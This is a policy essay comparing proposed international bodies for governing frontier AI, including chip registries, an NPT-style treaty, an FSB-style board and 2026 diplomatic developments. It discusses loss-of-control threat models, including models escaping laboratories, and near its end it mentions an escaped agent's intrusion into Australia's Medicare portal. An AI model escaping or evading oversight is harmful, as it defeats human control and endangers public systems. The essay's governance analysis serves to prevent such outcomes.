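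For AI, the organisation's auditors would look at a country's laws, its regulator's staff and its record of enforcement. National regulators would still inspect the companies. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Belfield's version focuses on chips because customs officers can identify a chip but can't tell whether engineers used AI to design a tractor.

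This kind of pressure can work without a vote in the Security Council. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks become wary of doing business there. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being put on the milder of these lists cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

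The threat would be much less effective against the United States. If the EU and Japan banned AI products from an uncertified United States, they would lose ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They couldn't threaten to withhold Nvidia's chips either, since Washington already controls those exports. China would be easier to hurt, but it increasingly makes its own chips. Certification could therefore raise standards in dozens of countries that import AI without changing much in the United States and China, which lead its development.

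Certification could reduce the concentration of capability among countries. The United States can change which countries may buy advanced chips at any time. With published criteria, a country such as Poland or Kenya would know how to qualify. But the exporting governments would have to accept the organisation's decisions, and the United States would be unlikely to allow sales to a country it distrusted just because international auditors had approved that country's regulator.

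### A treaty on who may build

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the other members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to work towards disarmament.

An AI treaty could let a few states, or one joint project, train models above a set limit. Other members would stay below it in return for guaranteed use of the models. Belfield describes a joint project between the United States and its allies, run with private companies at highly secure sites. It would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single multinational laboratory and a ban on the most advanced AI development everywhere else.

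International inspectors would check that nobody else was training above the limit, mainly by tracking chips. A state that refused inspections would lose access to the chips and the models.

Such a treaty could reduce the risk of losing control of a model more than the other designs could, because there would be fewer places for a model to escape from and less pressure to skip tests. But if the permitted laboratory lost control of its best model, nobody else would have a model of similar strength to defend against it.

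The treaty would also write the concentration of capability into law. Countries that gave up building frontier models would depend on a promise of access. The June order against Anthropic showed how quickly Washington can withdraw access. The nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to work towards disarmament. The promise would be more credible if member states ran copies of the model on their own chips in their own territory, but each copy would be another target for thieves. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, and in 2024 no AI company met even the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

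### A board of national authorities

The Financial Stability Board is a looser model. The G20, a group of large economies, created it in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors, including those of the United States, China and the EU. They decide by consensus, review how well each other's rules work, and have no legal duty to follow the board's recommendations.

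The board still has influence. It publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national supervisors make those banks hold more capital. An AI board could similarly list the most important developers and agree on the tests each should pass. National authorities would inspect the companies, and a government that ignored the board would face criticism from the other members but no penalty.

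The Financial Stability Board (FSB) works because its members can enforce rules in their own jurisdictions. A British financial regulator can force a failing bank to close, but the government's AI testers in Britain and the United States depend on companies' agreement. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers to require access and to stop a model among the gaps in British regulation. If governments founded a similar board for AI now, the European Commission would be one of the few members able to enforce the board's recommendations.

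| | Inspectorate | Certified countries | Treaty on who may build | Board of authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | National regulators, with international inspectors checking on them | National regulators, whom international auditors assess | International inspectors | National authorities |
| What they verify | Declared data centres and training runs | Whether each country supervises its developers | Whether anyone else trains above the limit | Whether developers pass the agreed tests |
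| If a state refuses | Report to the Security Council | Loss of trade in chips or AI products | Loss of chips and access to models | Criticism from other members |
| Effect on loss of control | Finds secret training; needs a wider mandate to prevent accidents | Raises weak national standards | Fewer places for an escape | Shared tests and faster warnings |
| Effect on concentration | Small, unless benefit-sharing is well funded | Fairer access to chips, if exporters cooperate | Makes it permanent, in return for promised access | Small |

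### Can inspectors count AI as they count plutonium?

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of chips needed for a large training run. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days with Nvidia H100s at 40 per cent efficiency, a developer would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

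The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to notice if 0.16 per cent of them went missing. That is easier than it sounds. Belfield suggests a registry in which every advanced chip has its own identity, backed by random audits. If auditors picked 1,900 chips at random from a registry of 20 million and asked to see each one, the chance that they would miss all the diverted chips is:

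(1 − 0.0016)¹⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A few thousand spot checks a year could therefore reveal a large diversion, though auditors would also have to verify that chips reported as broken really were. The checks wouldn't find unregistered chips, such as those smuggled into China. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

The concentrated supply chain makes a chip registry practical. Belfield points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Inspectors could record nearly every new advanced chip by watching a handful of factories, if the host governments agreed.

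However, the amount worth counting changes much faster for AI. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would reduce the 32,000 chips to 4,000, as if the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen from 8 kilograms to 1. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

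Private companies own most AI chips and use them for much besides training, so inspectors would need usage records or special hardware in addition to a count of the chips. Companies and governments would worry that foreign inspectors might learn their secrets.

Counting chips doesn't help much once a model exists. Plutonium is radioactive and can't be copied, but a model's weights can fit on a single large hard drive, and a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place. The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful as a guide to preventing very large secret training runs over the next few years, and offers little help with an agent that escapes from a laboratory that has registered all its chips.

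### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026 the G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian-les-Bains, France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and analyze the risks impartially.

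Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. Washington had issued its order against Anthropic five days earlier, so the other governments had just seen what depending on American leadership could mean. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

In July, Hassabis gave more detail, proposing an American-led body that would vet models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by American brokers, that licenses and fines them under a government agency's supervision. Most brokers are legally required to join. An AI body built the same way could draw on the companies' expertise and money, but the leading developers would then be funding the body that decides when their competitors may release a model.

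Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends adding governments and civil society to the standards process and making the results binding. It cites the anti-money-laundering task force FATF and the Basel Committee, which sets capital rules for banks that national regulators enforce. The article dates the committee to the 2008 crisis, but central bankers founded it in 1974, and it wrote the Basel III rules after the crisis. Basel is a less encouraging precedent than Brookings suggests, because in 2025 the United States still hadn't applied the final part of Basel III, which the committee agreed on in 2017.

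Brookings also wants the standards to cover competition, such as whether smaller developers can get computing power. Its proposal is one of the few international ones to address concentration among companies, but it doesn't explain who would enforce the standards against an American company if Washington chose not to.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

An OpenAI executive said Altman's forum reminded Carney of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney used to chair (Hemmadi, 2026, *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*). In mid-September Carney said publicly that a similar "technology stability" body would make sense. By then the FSB's current chair, Andrew Bailey, had warned the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Bailey also thought that G20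 countries lacked systems for managing the deployment of advanced models (Reuters, 2026, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*).

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with G20 countries on 18 September and with the G7 four days later. He said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). That goes well beyond the financial model, the FSB, which doesn't examine individual banks. To test models, the board would need technical staff, secure facilities and a right of access, or members willing to test on its behalf.

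In Europe, the November open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain also endorsed the proposed board. On 3 December Solomon said governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Canada had not announced a founding agreement, a budget or a list of members.

### Twenty countries and an American refusal

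The leaders of Norway and Finland organised a joint statement for the UN General Assembly in September. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed levels of capability.

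The word "explore" commits the signatories to little. They include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). None of the leading American or Chinese developers was therefore headquartered in a signatory country.

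Trump told the General Assembly on the same day that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). His administration has been more willing to supervise developers at home. A White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Washington seems to object more to foreign control than to oversight itself, so a board of national authorities would fit its position better than an international inspectorate.

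After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections, the EU hoped that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make a global agreement more likely, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, thought that working with Congress would take time. Congress can pass domestic safety laws, but the US president negotiates with other governments, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An agreement between national regulators would avoid that vote.

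Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) sees the presidency as a chance to lead on preventing loss of control, but only if the United States and China take part.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Other campaigners want firmer limits. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than a month left before that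 deadline, governments had not announced such an agreement.

### The UN's panel and China's organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel has 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel covers only civilian AI and can't inspect companies or demand documents from them. Its reports could still help smaller countries that have no testing institute and give negotiators a shared account of how capable the models are.

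The dialogue gives every UN member a voice, including countries that have no frontier developer but will feel the technology's effects. It can't adopt binding rules, and more than 190 governments would be slow to reach detailed agreement on something like containment.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 and offered to host it in Shanghai. Presenting the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies. The proposal emphasises shared development, common rules and help for poorer countries. That could make those countries less dependent on American companies, particularly if it came with open-weight models and cheap computing power, though some might come to depend on China instead. The plan didn't include international inspections of frontier laboratories, so other governments would learn little from it about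 a Chinese model that escaped.

### With China or without it

A club of democracies would start with large advantages. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply much of what China needs to catch up. The members already share intelligence and would find it easier to let each other's experts into their laboratories. Hemmadi reports that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said after the Évian lunch that there was a consensus on aligning standards between democracies. Gomez also wants a democracy to hold second place in AI, an outcome that would benefit Cohere.

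The club would leave Chinese developers outside its rules, and might push them to hurry. Suppose six developers each have a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. Three of them are in the club, where strict rules cut the figure to 2 per cent. The chance of at least one accident is then:

1 − 0.98³ × 0.95³ ≈ 19%

If a body that included China applied equally strict rules to all six developers, the chance would fall to about 11 per cent. But it might have to accept weaker rules. If those reduced each developer's chance only to 4 per cent, the combined chance would be about 22 per cent, higher than with the club. In this example, the wider body does better than the club only if its rules bring every developer's chance below about 3.5 per cent. The calculation leaves out racing, which would make the club's result worse if Chinese developers took more risks to catch up.

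The club would also do little for countries that worry about concentration. A US-led coalition that kept chips from China would strengthen the United States, on which most other members already depend. Those members could ask for guaranteed access in return, but the guarantee would come from the government that cut them off in June.

Some experts want middle powers such as Canada to form a coalition apart from the United States and China. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June meeting in Ottawa where one speaker reported that staff at the leading American laboratories hoped for this because they didn't trust their own government. Another participant admitted that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause, since Canada doesn't have the chips to back it up. But middle powers can set conditions for selling to their customers. The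 AI Act already applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, and if Canada, Australia and Singapore adopted similar duties, a developer would lose more by staying out of all those markets. These rules still wouldn't reach models that companies never sell.

Membership can differ from task to task. Inspecting laboratories requires a great deal of trust, so a small group of governments could begin that work, while a wider group could agree to warn each other about accidents, which requires much less. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments agreed within five months on a convention that obliges a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed it during the Cold War because it required no inspections and each of them wanted the warning.

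An equivalent agreement for AI could require a government to notify any country whose systems an escaped agent had entered, within a day of finding out. Australia would then not have waited three months to learn about the intrusion into its Medicare portal, if OpenAI had noticed it and told the US government. The agreement would therefore depend on national laws that make companies report escapes to their own governments, including escapes during tests.
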